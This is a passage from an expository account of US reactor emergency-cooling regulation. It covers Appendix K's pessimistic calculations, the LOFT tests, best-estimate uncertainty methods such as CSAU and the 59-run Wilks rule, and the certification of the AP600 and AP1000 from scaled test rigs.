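The calculation also affected plants already running. Operators had six months to redo their analysis, and then had to stay within any operating limits the new analysis required. A plant might have to run at lower power because of a calculated temperature, even though nothing in the plant had changed.

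The calculation was still inaccurate. The AEC wrote in 1974 that its treatment of heat loss during blowdown probably made the calculated fuel temperature several hundred degrees too high, but that there was no accepted better method. The 2,200°F result was calculated under a fixed procedure, and operators who used it as a forecast of a real accident would have been misled.

### The LOFT experiments

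LOFT ran its first loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core in December 1978, almost five years after the AEC issued the rule. The reactor could produce 50 megawatts of heat, about a sixtieth as much as a large commercial plant. Time reported that the core reached 960°F, that emergency water began to arrive after 17 seconds, and that the temperature soon fell to 300°F.

The peak was 1,240°F below the legal limit, but this overstates the margin because the reactor was running at only about half power. Tests at about three-quarters power reached roughly 1,190°F in May 1979 and 1,480°F in June 1982.

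In the first two tests, some of the original cooling water flowed back through the core within seconds and cooled the cladding before the emergency water arrived. Programs that did not reproduce this cooling calculated a hotter core than the instruments measured. A calculation under Appendix K must leave it out, because the appendix does not allow the calculation to assume that efficient boiling returns during blowdown. The AEC's staff had suggested in 1973 that such boiling might return from time to time, so the error was in the direction they expected. For the 1982 test, the operators cut off the pumps early to prevent this cooling, which helps explain the higher temperature.

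LOFT's engineers predicted the test results blind, and the Idaho National Laboratory says each result confirmed the prediction or helped improve the next one. But LOFT's core was less than half as tall as a commercial one, and engineers later debated whether instruments attached to the outside of the cladding had helped cool it. The experiments made it much more likely that Appendix K erred on the safe side, but they could not measure the rule's margin for every plant.

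### What the pessimism could hide

Later research partly supported the AEC's choice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989) concluded that cladding in a real accident would be much cooler than the calculations required by Appendix K predicted. The rule had protected the public while knowledge was poor, but it had also restricted some plants in ways that turned out to be unnecessary.

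The same document complained that Appendix K had diverted the agency and industry from real safety matters into analyses based on assumptions "known to be nonphysical". The Three Mile Island accident partly supported this complaint. In March 1979, a valve at the Pennsylvania plant stuck open and water slowly escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water, and much of the core melted. Appendix K required companies to analyse small breaks, but the presidential commission on the accident criticised the industry and the NRC for concentrating on large ones. Operators need to know what an accident will probably look like on their instruments, and a deliberately distorted calculation is a poor guide to that.

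An assumption can also be pessimistic for one purpose and optimistic for another. Low pressure in the containment building slows the water rising through the core, so Appendix K requires a low estimate of that pressure. An engineer checking whether the building could burst needs a high estimate, so the two analyses can't use the same set of worst-case inputs.

A large overall margin can also hide errors in the parts. The Dougall-Rohsenow heat transfer formula overestimates how well the cladding cools under some conditions. In 1988, the NRC barred new models from using it in those conditions, but let companies keep using it in already approved models until changes or corrections reduced the model's overall margin by at least 50°F. This was reasonable if the rest of the calculation had plenty of margin, but it left in place a known error in the unsafe direction.

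Assuming extra decay heat in the calculation offers little protection against damage that the limits do not cover. Research since 1974 has found new ways for cladding to become brittle, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria* proposed new limits in response. The old limits were still in the regulations in July 2026, although since 1988 companies have been able to show that they meet them using a realistic calculation with a stated uncertainty. In 2025, according to the Federal Register, the NRC rejected a petition to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with caps on the share of fuel rods that rupture, set at 1% for a small break and 10% for a large one.

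## Realistic accident calculations with stated uncertainty

Since October 1988, US reactor operators have had two ways to show that their emergency cooling meets the legal limits. They can keep using the pessimistic assumptions of Appendix K, or they can calculate the accident as realistically as possible, estimate the uncertainty in the result, and show that the limits still hold with high probability. The realistic option gives up the protection of pessimistic assumptions, so it relies heavily on a good estimate of the uncertainty.

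### The 1988 amendment

By the 1980s, the NRC had good evidence of how much Appendix K overstated accident temperatures. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) describes a 1977 study in which analysts removed five pessimistic assumptions one after another and recalculated the accident after each change. Together, the changes lowered the peak temperature during reflood, when water rises back through the core, by about 700°F. In 1983, the NRC began accepting realistic methods for parts of the calculation, but companies still had to include everything Appendix K legally required.

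The NRC changed the law itself in September 1988 and gave its reasons in the Federal Register (1988). A company that chooses the realistic option must justify its claim that the model describes how the reactor would behave, compare the model with relevant experiments, and estimate the uncertainty from both the method and the inputs. It must allow for that uncertainty when comparing the result with the limits, so that there is "a high level of probability" of staying within them. The rule does not define "high", but the NRC wrote in the accompanying explanation that the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of possible results fall below, was adequate.

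NRC staff had also considered letting companies use realistic models without an uncertainty analysis, and lowering the 2,200°F and 17% limits to compensate. That would have given every company the same fixed margin, regardless of how good its model was. Under the option the agency chose, a company with a better-tested model can state a smaller uncertainty and run its plant closer to the limit. This rewards spending on experiments, but it also gives companies a reason to underestimate their models' errors.

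The NRC expected some plants to raise their power by about 5%, which it valued at $18 million to $127 million per plant. Westinghouse, which had supplied 47 operating plants and was supplying 10 more, said the accident calculation was limiting most of them. One commenter called the amendment illegal because its only purpose was to save money, and saw nothing wrong with large margins. The NRC replied that safety factors exist to cover uncertainty and can be smaller when there is less of it. It added that operators could use the new freedom to arrange fuel so that fewer neutrons hit the reactor vessel and its steel became brittle more slowly.

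The same commenter pointed out that full-scale data were still missing on whether steam would carry the emergency water out of the break, the problem Semiscale had exposed. The NRC answered that one full-scale test had already shown more margin than the small-scale tests suggested, and that the remaining tests would only reduce the uncertainty. It could not have been sure of the second claim before running those tests. Its better argument was that companies had to allow for the uncertainty in the meantime.

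Companies also asked to report only model errors that had made a plant look safer than it was. The NRC refused, because a large error in either direction casts doubt on the whole model. It also rejected a suggestion to let fuel suppliers reuse accident analyses made by others, because nobody would then be clearly responsible for correcting a mistake.

### Regulatory Guide 1.157

In May 1989, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued Regulatory Guide 1.157, which describes realistic calculations that its staff would accept. The NRC wants a realistic model to predict the average of the experimental data, whereas an Appendix K model could aim for the unfavourable end of the data. Analysts no longer have to combine conditions that cannot occur together. They must still start from a pessimistic accident, by assuming the most damaging single equipment failure and finding the worst size of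 break.

Under the guide, analysts should generally not use an empirical formula outside the range of the tests behind it. If they do, they have to judge the effect using the laws of physics, established data and repeated calculations with different inputs, and add it to the stated uncertainty.

Companies should also compare the program with tests at several sizes, because most of the experiments used rigs much smaller than a reactor. If the program's errors change with size and lead it to underestimate the danger in a full-size plant, the company should improve it. The NRC will not accept a program that can't handle the change of scale. Most of the large experiments also used electric heaters, so they could not test how the program models radioactive decay heat or the reaction between cladding and steam. Companies have to estimate those uncertainties separately.

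The staff chose 95% mainly for consistency with other nuclear calculations, and the guide states that a fully rigorous statistical treatment is neither practical nor required. A company that can justify assuming a normal distribution may add two standard deviations to the average. In an invented example, an average of 1,500°F and a standard deviation of 150°F give 1,800°F. This is 53°F above the 95th percentile of about 1,747°F, and the margin allows for doubt about the shape of the distribution.

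### The CSAU method

The NRC also wanted to prove that such an analysis was possible. It assembled a team from national laboratories, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a consulting firm and its own staff. The team developed a 14-step method called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU), where "code" means a computer program. Companies did not have to use this method, but the NRC planned to check their work with it.

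The analysts first choose one accident and one type of plant, because a program that is accurate for a large break may be inaccurate for a small one. For their demonstration, Boyack and colleagues chose a large break in an inlet pipe of a Westinghouse reactor with four cooling loops.

They then list the physical processes that occur in the accident and rank them by their effect on the safety limit. Measuring the uncertainty in every process would be impractical, so they use the ranking to decide where to focus. A group of experts ranked the processes using a structured procedure. Those they considered important included the flow through the break, the heat stored in the fuel, the behaviour of the pumps when steam mixes with the water, and the escape of emergency water. They also included steam binding, in which droplets leaving the core boil in the steam generators and the resulting pressure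 slows the water refilling the core.

The ranking is probably the method's weakest point. If the experts forget a process, they won't test it or assign it an uncertainty, however carefully they do the later steps. Harvey Brooks had made much the same complaint about experiments for Fermi 1.

Next, the analysts freeze the program at one version, so that nobody can improve it after seeing where it fails and then report the old tests as evidence for the new version. They check its documentation to see whether it adequately models each important process. The program used in the demonstration, TRAC, could not represent nitrogen dissolved in the emergency water.

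The analysts compare the frozen program with two kinds of experiments. Separate-effects tests isolate one process, such as heat passing from a hot rod to steam. Integral tests, such as those at Semiscale and LOFT, reproduce a whole accident in a small plant. The program divides a plant into cells, and the analysts must divide the test rigs and the full-size reactor in the same way. Otherwise they could choose a convenient division for each test and learn little about the reactor calculation.

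Comparing TRAC's predictions with tests at several sizes mattered a great deal for the escaping emergency water. The team had data from rigs at one-fifteenth, two-fifteenths and one-fifth of full size, and from a full-size one. TRAC predicted too much water reaching the bottom of the small vessels and too little reaching the bottom of the full-size vessel. With only the small rigs, the team could easily have concluded that TRAC was too optimistic about a reactor, when it was too pessimistic. The full-size error was on the safe side, but the small tests gave no guarantee that it would be.

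Finally, the analysts vary the uncertain inputs and combine the effects. The demonstration team used 184 calculated peak temperatures, changing up to four inputs at a time. For the blowdown, it varied seven inputs, including the conductivity of the fuel and the flow through the break. Because the program was slow, the team fitted simple formulas, called a response surface, to the program's results and applied them to 50,000 random combinations of inputs.

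### What the demonstration found

Random sampling covered only the inputs that the team had varied. The team calculated separate corrections for five other matters, including a heat transfer formula that the programmers had implemented wrongly and the missing model of dissolved nitrogen. The results in degrees Fahrenheit, which Boyack and colleagues presented in October 1988, were:

| | Blowdown | First reflood peak | Second reflood peak |
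| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average peak before corrections | 1,162 | 978 | 758 |
| 95th percentile before corrections | 1,447 | 1,399 | 1,336 |
| Total of separate corrections | +110 | +84 | +236 |
| 95th percentile after corrections | 1,557 | 1,483 | 1,572 |

The highest calculated cladding temperature, 1,572°F, was 628°F below the legal limit. The team concluded that the plant had a significant margin. It did not analyse oxidation or hydrogen separately because the cladding stayed too cool for either to matter.

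The corrections moved the hottest moment of the accident from the blowdown to the second reflood peak. Correcting the faulty heat transfer formula added 160°F to that peak, accounting for steam binding added 106°F, and using the full-scale data on escaping water took off 34°F.

The NRC's full account of the method, *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*, is dated December 1989. By then, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the NRC's standing committee of outside experts, had endorsed the method in a letter, *Code Scaling, Applicability, and Uncertainty (CSAU) Methodology for Determination of Uncertainty* (1989). One member, Harold Lewis, thought the endorsement was too generous and added his own comments.

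Lewis wrote that "sensitivity is not uncertainty". Varying an input shows how much the answer depends on it, but not how far the true value might be from the assumed one. Comparing the program's results with experiments could help, but its developers had used such comparisons to improve it, so its remaining error in new circumstances was unknown. Lewis wanted to know the chance that a real accident would be 100°F hotter than calculated, and thought CSAU did little to help estimate it.

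Lewis had a point about the inputs. The team gave every value within an input's range the same probability because the published data did not favour any particular distribution. The 95th percentile therefore depended partly on where the team set the ends of each range. But Lewis gave too little credit to the method's separate corrections, which estimated the program's own errors and came to as much as 236°F.

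### Deriving the 59-run rule

CSAU's response surfaces become harder to use as the number of uncertain inputs grows, because analysts need more runs to fit them. Many companies have since turned to a simpler method that uses mathematics the statistician Samuel Wilks published in the early 1940s. Mendizábal and Pelayo (2008), in *Regulatory Challenges Posed by the "Best-estimate Plus Uncertainty" Methodologies*, describe this method from their experience at Spain's nuclear regulator.

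The analysts draw a value for every uncertain input at random from its stated distribution and run the program once. They repeat this with fresh values each time, so the runs are independent. Let T be the temperature that 95% of all possible results fall below. Nobody knows T, but each run has a 95% chance of falling below it. The chance that all n runs fall below it is:

0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 = 0.95^n

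If at least one run reaches T or higher, the highest result is a safe upper bound for 95% of outcomes. The chance of this is:

confidence = 1 − 0.95^n

A 95/95 statement is a claim, made with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of possible outcomes lie within a stated bound. Using the highest result as that bound requires at least 59 runs, which give 95.15% confidence, while 58 runs give 94.9%.

Suppose the hottest of 59 runs gives a peak of 1,940°F and the next hottest gives 1,905°F (invented figures). The company reports 1,940°F, and the plant passes because this is below the 2,200°F limit. One of the two 95s is the share of possible accidents, of the kind analysed, in which the cladding stays at or below the reported bound. The other is the level of confidence in that bound. If the company repeated the whole exercise many times, about 5% of its sets of 59 runs would by chance miss the hot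 cases and give a bound that was too low.

The number of uncertain inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so 59 runs are enough whether the analysts vary seven inputs or seventy. The results also don't need to follow a normal distribution.

The bound does depend heavily on chance. On average, the highest of 59 results covers 59/60, or about 98%, of outcomes, which is more than the company needs. A company can often get a lower bound by paying for more runs. To use the second-highest result, it needs enough runs for at least two to reach T, with a confidence of:

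1 − 0.95^n − n × 0.05 × 0.95^(n−1)

This first reaches 95% at 93 runs. For the third-highest result, the number is 124.

The company has to choose the number of runs beforehand. If exactly 95% of a plant's possible outcomes stay below 2,200°F, there is about a 5% chance that all of 59 runs will fall below that limit. If the company could draw ten sets of 59 and submit the best, the chance of having a passing set would rise to about 39%. Mendizábal and Pelayo advise regulators to check whether a company keeps the same random numbers when it repeats an analysis after correcting an error, because the statistical conclusions depend on this.

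They also discuss runs that crash. Analysts can usually finish these by changing the time step. If that fails, they should tell the program's developers and draw a replacement only if the developers believe the fault does not affect the program's ability to simulate the accident. Extreme inputs may be the most likely to crash the program, so dropping them could remove the hottest results.

Regulatory Guide 1.157 called for 95% probability but did not require a stated confidence level. Similar criteria exist elsewhere. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion*, by Kloos and Pointner (2016) of the German safety organisation GRS, describes one that requires at least a 95% probability that the cladding does not exceed 1,200°C (2,192°F).

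### Testing several limits at once

A company must also meet the limits on oxidation and hydrogen. The highest temperature in 59 runs is a 95/95 bound on temperature, and the highest oxidation is a 95/95 bound on oxidation. But the accidents with the hottest cladding may not be the ones with the most oxidation. If 5% of outcomes exceed the temperature bound and a different 5% exceed the oxidation bound, only 90% are within both. An unlucky sample could also make either bound too low, so the confidence that both hold can be less than 95%.

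The company needs more runs to say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of outcomes are within both calculated bounds. In the worst case, a different run sets each bound, and the calculation is the same as for using the second-highest result. Two quantities then require 93 runs, and three require 124.

Mendizábal and Pelayo point out that the extra runs are unnecessary when the only question is whether the plant complies. The limits are fixed in advance, so the analysts test only one thing, whether each run meets all of them. If all 59 runs pass, the company can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of outcomes meet all the limits together. The company needs the extra runs when it wants to state joint bounds on the quantities themselves, for instance to show how much margin is left for later corrections.

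Random sampling creates another difficulty for operating plants. A licence limits conditions such as power and pressure, and an Appendix K analyst can set those conditions to their permitted extremes and run one calculation. Random samples mostly fall well inside the permitted range, so to support operation at the limits, the company might have to fix the conditions there and do another full set of runs. Mendizábal and Pelayo considered it unsettled whether this was necessary.

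### What the 59 runs leave out

Suppose the program in the earlier example leaves out a process that would make the cladding 300°F hotter. All 59 results are then 300°F too low, and the reported 1,940°F should be 2,240°F, which is above the limit. Doing 5,900 runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Before the Semiscale tests, analysts who varied the inputs to their programs would have found emergency water refilling the vessel every time, because the calculations assumed that it would.

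The confidence figure also depends on the distributions chosen for the inputs. If analysts make an input's range too narrow, the calculated results will vary too little. Mendizábal and Pelayo therefore want regulators to concentrate on how the company estimated the inputs. When an analyst has only a few measurements, the estimated distribution is itself uncertain and should be skewed towards more dangerous values. When data are very scarce, they suggest fixing the input at a pessimistic value, which is a partial return to the Appendix K approach. They also think analysts should assume that results are not normally distributed unless there is strong evidence that they are, since a wrong assumption can cause analysts to miss the hottest cases.

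The 59-run calculation can therefore support a licence only if experiments have already shown that the model is close to reality. The 1988 US rule accordingly requires comparison with experiments and does not mention 59 runs.

### Regulatory Guide 1.203 and the order of work

Regulatory Guide 1.157 covers only loss-of-coolant accidents. In December 2005, the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.203, which applies similar principles to the other accidents and disturbances that a plant's design must handle. The NRC confirmed in the notice announcing the guide, *Regulatory Guide* (2006), that previously approved models would remain acceptable.

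The guide responded to problems in earlier reviews. In *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1120 and Standard Review Plan Section 15.0.2* (2002), the ACRS traced the guide to lessons from the Maine Yankee plant and from the review of the AP600 reactor. In December 1995, an anonymous letter alleged that Maine Yankee's company had used inadequate accident calculations to justify raising the plant's power. The NRC restricted the plant to about 90% of its licensed power the following month.

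The new guide has 20 steps in four stages:

1. Define what the model has to do. The company specifies the accident, the plant and the quantities to compare with the limits, then ranks the processes that matter.
2. Assemble the evidence. It works out how the processes change with size, then collects or commissions experiments and estimates their errors.
3. Build the model, or adapt an existing one.
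4. Assess the model. The company checks the individual formulas, then the whole calculation, and estimates the remaining errors.

The company then decides whether the model is adequate and goes back to an earlier stage if it isn't. It has to decide what would count as good evidence before it knows how well the model will perform, because a company that began with its favourite program could too easily choose accidents and tests that suited that program.

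The NRC's matching instructions for its own staff, *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), explain where reviewers should look for extrapolation. Like an airflow program, an accident program starts from conservation laws. These contain more unknowns than equations, so programmers add formulas, for example for the heat passing from metal to steam. Many of these formulas are approximations that work only in a limited range, so a program whose core physics is sound can still fail outside its validation domain.

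Reviewers should check that the company has tested all its models over the full range of accident conditions, using the frozen version of the program and the same settings as in the plant calculation. The NRC warns that even small changes to a program can have unexpected effects. Reviewers also compare all the important measurements with the predictions, because a program can get the temperature right by overestimating both heating and cooling. Records from working plants usually count only as supporting evidence, since their instruments seldom give enough detail.

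The documentation has to be complete enough for a qualified engineer to understand the model without asking its developers. It covers the accident, the theory, the tests, the uncertainties and instructions for users. The company must also have a quality assurance programme for controlling versions of the code, training its users and correcting errors. Regulatory Guide 1.203 adds peer review at key steps, with some reviewers from outside the development team. Peer review helps catch processes the developers forgot to include in the model, which no statistical test can find.

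### Industry's objection and the graded approach

The NRC published the first draft in December 2000, and companies complained about the burden. They mostly worried about going through the whole process for a small change to a method the agency had already approved. After a workshop with industry, NRC staff added a section on adjusting the effort to the case, and the ACRS supported it. The rest of the draft stayed much the same.

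Under this graded approach, the amount of work depends on how new the method is, how complicated the accident is, how pessimistic the model is and how much the plant has changed. A company that updates one formula in an approved model may need only a few new comparisons with experiments, while one with a new reactor and a new program needs the full process. Under the reviewer guidance, the formality of the ranking similarly depends on the importance and complexity of the accident.

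The compromise seems sensible, but somebody has to decide which changes count as small. A company that wants to save money will tend to see its changes as minor, so the NRC should check, for the reasons in its own warning about small changes.

The NRC later made its demand for experiments more explicitly conditional. In the 2005 text, companies "must" perform both separate-effects and integral tests. A 2013 version, also titled *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* but written for a proposed small reactor called mPower, requires these tests only if existing knowledge and test data are insufficient. Reusing good data is reasonable, although the company then has to show that the old tests apply to the new design.

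### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

The basic guidance has changed little. In August 2025, the NRC still listed the original 1989 edition of Regulatory Guide 1.157, although a 2013 review had identified issues for future consideration. In July 2026, the agency's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports* still listed the March 2007 revision of the reviewer guidance.

The larger changes would affect when companies have to use these methods and who checks them. In late 2025, the NRC released draft guidance that would let its staff treat pipe breaks at certain locations as outside the accidents a plant must be designed to handle, according to Morgan Lewis' *Proposed Guidance for Evaluating LOCAs Encourages Early Adopters of New Approaches* (2025). If the NRC adopts it, a company could argue that a particular break is too unlikely to need the standard analysis, and the decision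 would depend on a prediction of how often pipes break.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting operators change some of their methods without prior review. This would extend the graded approach, but each operator would judge for itself whether a change to a frozen program had any unexpected effects.

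## The AP600 and AP1000: a reactor design certified from scaled tests

On 26 June 1992, Westinghouse asked the NRC to certify the AP600, a 600-megawatt reactor, according to the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation Report Related to Certification of the AP600 Standard Design* (1998). After an accident, gravity, compressed gas and the natural rise of hot water would keep the core cool without pumps. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation Report Related to Certification of the AP1000 Standard Design* (2004) says the industry had very little experience with such "passive" systems, apart from gas-pressurised water tanks.

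Design certification, one of the options the NRC added in 1989, approves a plant's design by regulation before anyone has chosen a site or ordered a plant. The AP600 became the third certified design in December 1999, according to the NRC's *Early Site Permits, Standard Design Certifications, and Combined Licenses* (2003). Nobody has built an AP600. The case for its safety relied on computer programs and test rigs, and the largest rig that reproduced the whole cooling system had about a thirtieth of the plant's volume.

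### Cooling a core by gravity

If a small pipe breaks, the pressure falls and valves open below two core makeup tanks, which hold cold water at reactor pressure. Cold water sinks into the reactor and hot water replaces it, until steam enters the connecting pipes and the tanks begin to drain. When either tank falls to 67.5% of its volume, the first of four stages of valves opens to let steam out of the reactor. Timers open the next two stages. At 20%, the fourth stage opens wide pipes straight into the containment building. The gas-pressurised tanks add their water once the pressure drops below about 700 psi, and finally a large storage tank inside the building drains into the reactor. Steam in the building condenses on the cold steel shell and runs back down for reuse.

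The last step leaves little room for error. The storage tank can't drain until the pressure in the reactor is within about 14 psi of the pressure in the building, roughly the pressure under 10 metres of water. Because the tank drains by gravity, a little unexpected back-pressure that a pump could overcome may stop the flow. Testing each component separately also would not show whether the sequence worked, because the level in the makeup tanks triggers the valves, and the valves have to lower the pressure before the storage tank can drain.

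### What 10 CFR 50.43(e) requires

The rule on untried safety features, in eCFR's *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications*, covers reactors that differ significantly from the water-cooled designs licensed before 1997. It also covers any that use "simplified, inherent, passive, or other innovative means" to stay safe. (When the NRC reviewed the AP600, very similar wording was in section 52.47.) An applicant can satisfy the rule by meeting three conditions:

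1. Analysis, suitable tests, experience or a combination has demonstrated the performance of each safety feature.
2. The same kinds of evidence show that the features' effects on one another are acceptable.
3. There are enough data on the features to assess the analytical tools over a sufficient range of normal operation, disturbances and accidents.

The third condition largely prevents a company from proving a feature by analysis alone, which the first seems to allow, because the company also needs data to check the analysis. Unlike the aviation rule on seats, section 50.43(e) does not require a similar product that has already passed a test. It also doesn't define "sufficient", so the NRC has to judge how much data is enough.

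The alternative is to test a prototype plant over the same range of conditions. The NRC may then add requirements on the site, safety features or operation to protect the public during the tests. In its 2003 proposal, the NRC described a prototype as a licensed reactor representative of the final design "in all features and size", which could also sell electricity. In *Rulemaking on Early Site Permits, Design Certifications, and Combined Licenses*, Parler (1989) told the commissioners that the draft certification rule would require prototype tests wherever existing analyses and experience did not support certification. Westinghouse relied on smaller tests rather than a prototype, which gives the best evidence but requires the company to pay for a full-size plant before it knows whether the design is acceptable.

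### Three rigs for one reactor

Three rigs reproduced the whole cooling system, with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel.

| | SPES-2 | APEX | ROSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place | Piacenza, Italy | Oregon State University | Japan |
| Height compared with the AP600 | Full | One-quarter | Full |
| Volume compared with the AP600 | 1/395 | 1/192 | About 1/30 |
| Highest pressure | Same as the plant | About 400 psi | Same as the plant |
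| Main use | From the break until the storage tank drains steadily | Low-pressure stages and long-term cooling | Independent tests for the NRC |

SPES-2 could start at a real plant's temperature and pressure, but its proportions distorted the heat flow. It had the AP600's full height and 1/395 of its volume, so its parts had about 1/395 of the cross-section and 1/20 of the diameter, and each litre of water touched about 20 times as much metal. Early in a test the rig lost too much heat to its surroundings, so the operators turned up the heaters. Later the hot metal boiled too much water, so the engineers enlarged the fourth-stage openings to release the extra steam. They also built thin-walled makeup tanks inside pressurised outer vessels to leave less metal for the steam to warm. SPES-2 had one pump in each cooling loop where the AP600 has two, because it was converted from a model of an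 older kind of plant.

Oregon State built APEX specifically for the AP600, with a layout much closer to the plant's. Its low height made events happen faster. Water falling through a height h reaches a speed of √(2gh), where g is the acceleration of gravity, so water falling a quarter as far reaches half the speed and takes half the time. APEX could follow the cooling system for many hours of simulated time after an accident, but it couldn't reproduce the high pressure at the start.

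The rigs also had ordinary faults. NRC staff noted that a wrongly installed valve in APEX let water pass between two injection lines. In a test meant to represent a 1-inch break, about as much water escaped as from a 2-inch break, and nobody established why. The staff still accepted the data for checking computer programs, because instruments had measured the escaping water directly.

The core stayed covered with water in all the accidents that Westinghouse simulated at Piacenza and Oregon State, according to Westinghouse's *Conclusions and Application of Scaling Studies* (2001). The flow oscillated in several tests. NRC staff thought some of these oscillations could also occur in a real plant but would stop while there was still plenty of water above the core.

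### How a ratio connects a rig to a plant

As at Semiscale, engineers used the rigs to check the computer programs that simulate the plant. The check is useful only if the same physical effects dominate in both the rig and the plant, which engineers test with dimensionless ratios.

Take a vessel that holds a mass M of boiling water. A tank supplies W kilograms of water a second, already close to boiling, while heat Q boils some of the water away. If boiling one kilogram takes an amount of heat h, then:

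dM/dt = W − Q/h

Now divide the mass by its starting value M₀, and count time in units of M₀/W, the time the tank needs to supply that much water. Writing m for M/M₀ and s for tW/M₀ gives:

dm/ds = 1 − Π, where Π = Q/(hW)

The equation no longer contains the vessel's size, and its only remaining parameter is Π, the ratio of water boiled away to water supplied. The vessel fills if Π is below 1 and empties if Π is above 1. Two vessels with the same Π follow the same curve, even if one is hundreds of times larger.

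In an invented example, a plant produces 30 megawatts of heat and receives 40 kilograms of water a second, while a rig produces 0.4 megawatts and receives 0.6 kilograms a second. Boiling a kilogram of water takes about 2.26 megajoules at atmospheric pressure, so Π is 0.33 in the plant and 0.30 in the rig. The rig's value divided by the plant's is 0.89.

A real analysis has many such ratios, which engineers call Pi groups. For the AP600, a rig counted as properly scaled for a given ratio if its value was between half and twice the plant's, according to NRC's *Applicability of AP600 Standard Plant Design Analysis Codes, Test Program and Exemptions* (2002). This is loose beside the 10% tolerances for seat models, but it measures how closely the rig resembles the plant, and the program's error is a separate matter. Some of Westinghouse's figures for a later, larger version of the reactor, the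 AP1000, show why it needed more than one rig:

| Stage and quantity compared | SPES-2 divided by plant | APEX divided by plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural circulation: share of steam in the flow leaving the core | 0.71 | 5.0 |
| First three valve stages: steam released, relative to the system's steam volume | 1.26 | 5.58 |
| Fourth valve stage: conditions at which steam starts to carry water out | 0.14 | 0.69 |
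| Later injection: share of steam in the flow leaving the core | Well below 0.5 | 1.24 |

SPES-2 represents the early stages acceptably and APEX the later ones. But analysts had to choose which ratios to calculate. Westinghouse's basic analysis of the AP600 used about 40, while two national laboratories working for the NRC used 38 and 127. The choice depends on the equations, which can omit relevant effects. The equation above, for example, ignores water that fast-moving steam sweeps out of the vessel, so two vessels with the same Π could behave quite differently if one lost much more water in this way.

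### How the programs performed

Westinghouse made a blind prediction for the heat exchanger that sits in the storage tank and removes heat from the reactor. The company had derived its heat transfer formula from tests on three straight tubes, but the AP600's exchanger has several hundred C-shaped ones. ROSA also had C-shaped tubes, and NRC staff gave the company the measured flow and temperature of the water entering them, along with the temperatures in the surrounding tank. Westinghouse then calculated the temperatures along the tubes and at their outlet. According to the NRC, its answers were within a few degrees of the measurements at all times and places. This was good evidence for the formula, but the company was given the flow through the exchanger and did not have to predict it.

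Predictions made before the SPES-2 tests were weaker evidence. A contractor, Ansaldo, had made them with a program that Westinghouse was not using for certification, so they provided little information about the programs that the NRC was reviewing.

The NRC also ran its own calculations. Taylor (1996), in *Thermal-Hydraulic Five-Year Research Plan*, told the commissioners that the basis of the agency's computer programs was 20 to 30 years old and that they were originally written to analyse large pipe breaks. Developers had adapted them to passive reactors piece by piece. The programs ran slowly, often needed the user to intervene, and gave results that were hard to interpret. They were still a useful check, because a mistake in Westinghouse's programs would not necessarily appear in the NRC's.

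### Reusing the tests for a larger reactor

The AP1000 produces about 3,400 megawatts of heat, 76% more than the AP600's 1,933, with the same general layout. Westinghouse's *AP1000 PIRT and Scaling Assessment* (2001) argued that the AP600 tests were sufficient for the new design, which the company regarded as an incremental change.

NRC staff checked this claim component by component and accepted most of it. The first three stages of valves were identical in the two designs and would work at very similar pressures. The AP1000's makeup tanks were wider, but their main ratios were close to those in the tests. Its heat exchanger had about 22% more surface, with tubes of the same diameter and spacing. The calculated heat flow per unit of surface was within the range of the test data and far below the level at which a layer of steam would insulate the tubes. In each case, the staff accepted the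 old tests because they covered the physical conditions expected in the new plant.

The staff did not accept the tests for the fourth stage of valves. These valves connect to the hot legs, the pipes that carry hot water away from the reactor core. The hot legs were still 31 inches wide, and if 76% more steam flows through a pipe of the same width at the same pressure, it moves 76% faster. The steam's drag on the water grows roughly with the square of its speed, so the drag would be about three times as strong. The steam could therefore carry much more water out through the valves when the reactor is expected to hold the least water.

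Westinghouse predicted when this would start with a formula of the following kind:

Fr = C₁ × (h/d)^C₂

Fr, the Froude number, compares the speed of the steam with the effect of gravity on the water. Here h is the distance from the top of the main pipe down to the water, and d is the width of the branch pipe leading to the valves. C₁ and C₂ come from experiments and depend on the shape and direction of the branch. In the experiments behind existing formulas, the branch was less than a tenth as wide as the main pipe. The AP1000's branch was 18 inches wide, or 58% of the main pipe's width, so the formula was being used well outside its validation domain.

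Westinghouse and the NRC also disagreed about APEX. Westinghouse considered the rig adequate because its ratio of 0.69 was inside the accepted band. NRC staff used different ratios and concluded that APEX was distorted in the unsafe direction during the early part of this stage. They also found that no existing rig properly represented how steam would carry water out of the space above the core. The NRC told Westinghouse in its letter of 25 March 2002 that there were not enough data to check the programs on this point.

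Westinghouse objected but added a new set of tests. Engineers modified the APEX rig in 2002, raising the heater power by 67% and the flow area of the fourth-stage valves by 76%. They also put more holes in the plate above the heaters to reproduce jets of steam near the hot legs. They did not change the steam generators because these could already remove more heat than the tests required.

The 2003 tests included a complete break of an injection line, with one fourth-stage valve failing to open. Comparing the programs with the new data exposed deficiencies, and the review of small breaks then required extra calculations. The NRC also sponsored eight tests of accidents beyond those the plant's design must handle. It certified the AP1000 in January 2006.

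Westinghouse had followed a recognised method and concluded that it needed no new tests. The NRC found the problem because it had the staff and money to repeat the analysis with different ratios.

### Acceptance criteria fixed before construction

A company can pair a certified design with a combined licence, which permits construction and, if the finished plant meets certain conditions, operation. The NRC therefore settles most safety questions before construction, whereas it can leave them open when it issues a construction permit. The licence lists the inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC) that will show whether the company has built the plant as approved. Each item states a design commitment, how the company will check it and what result counts as a pass.

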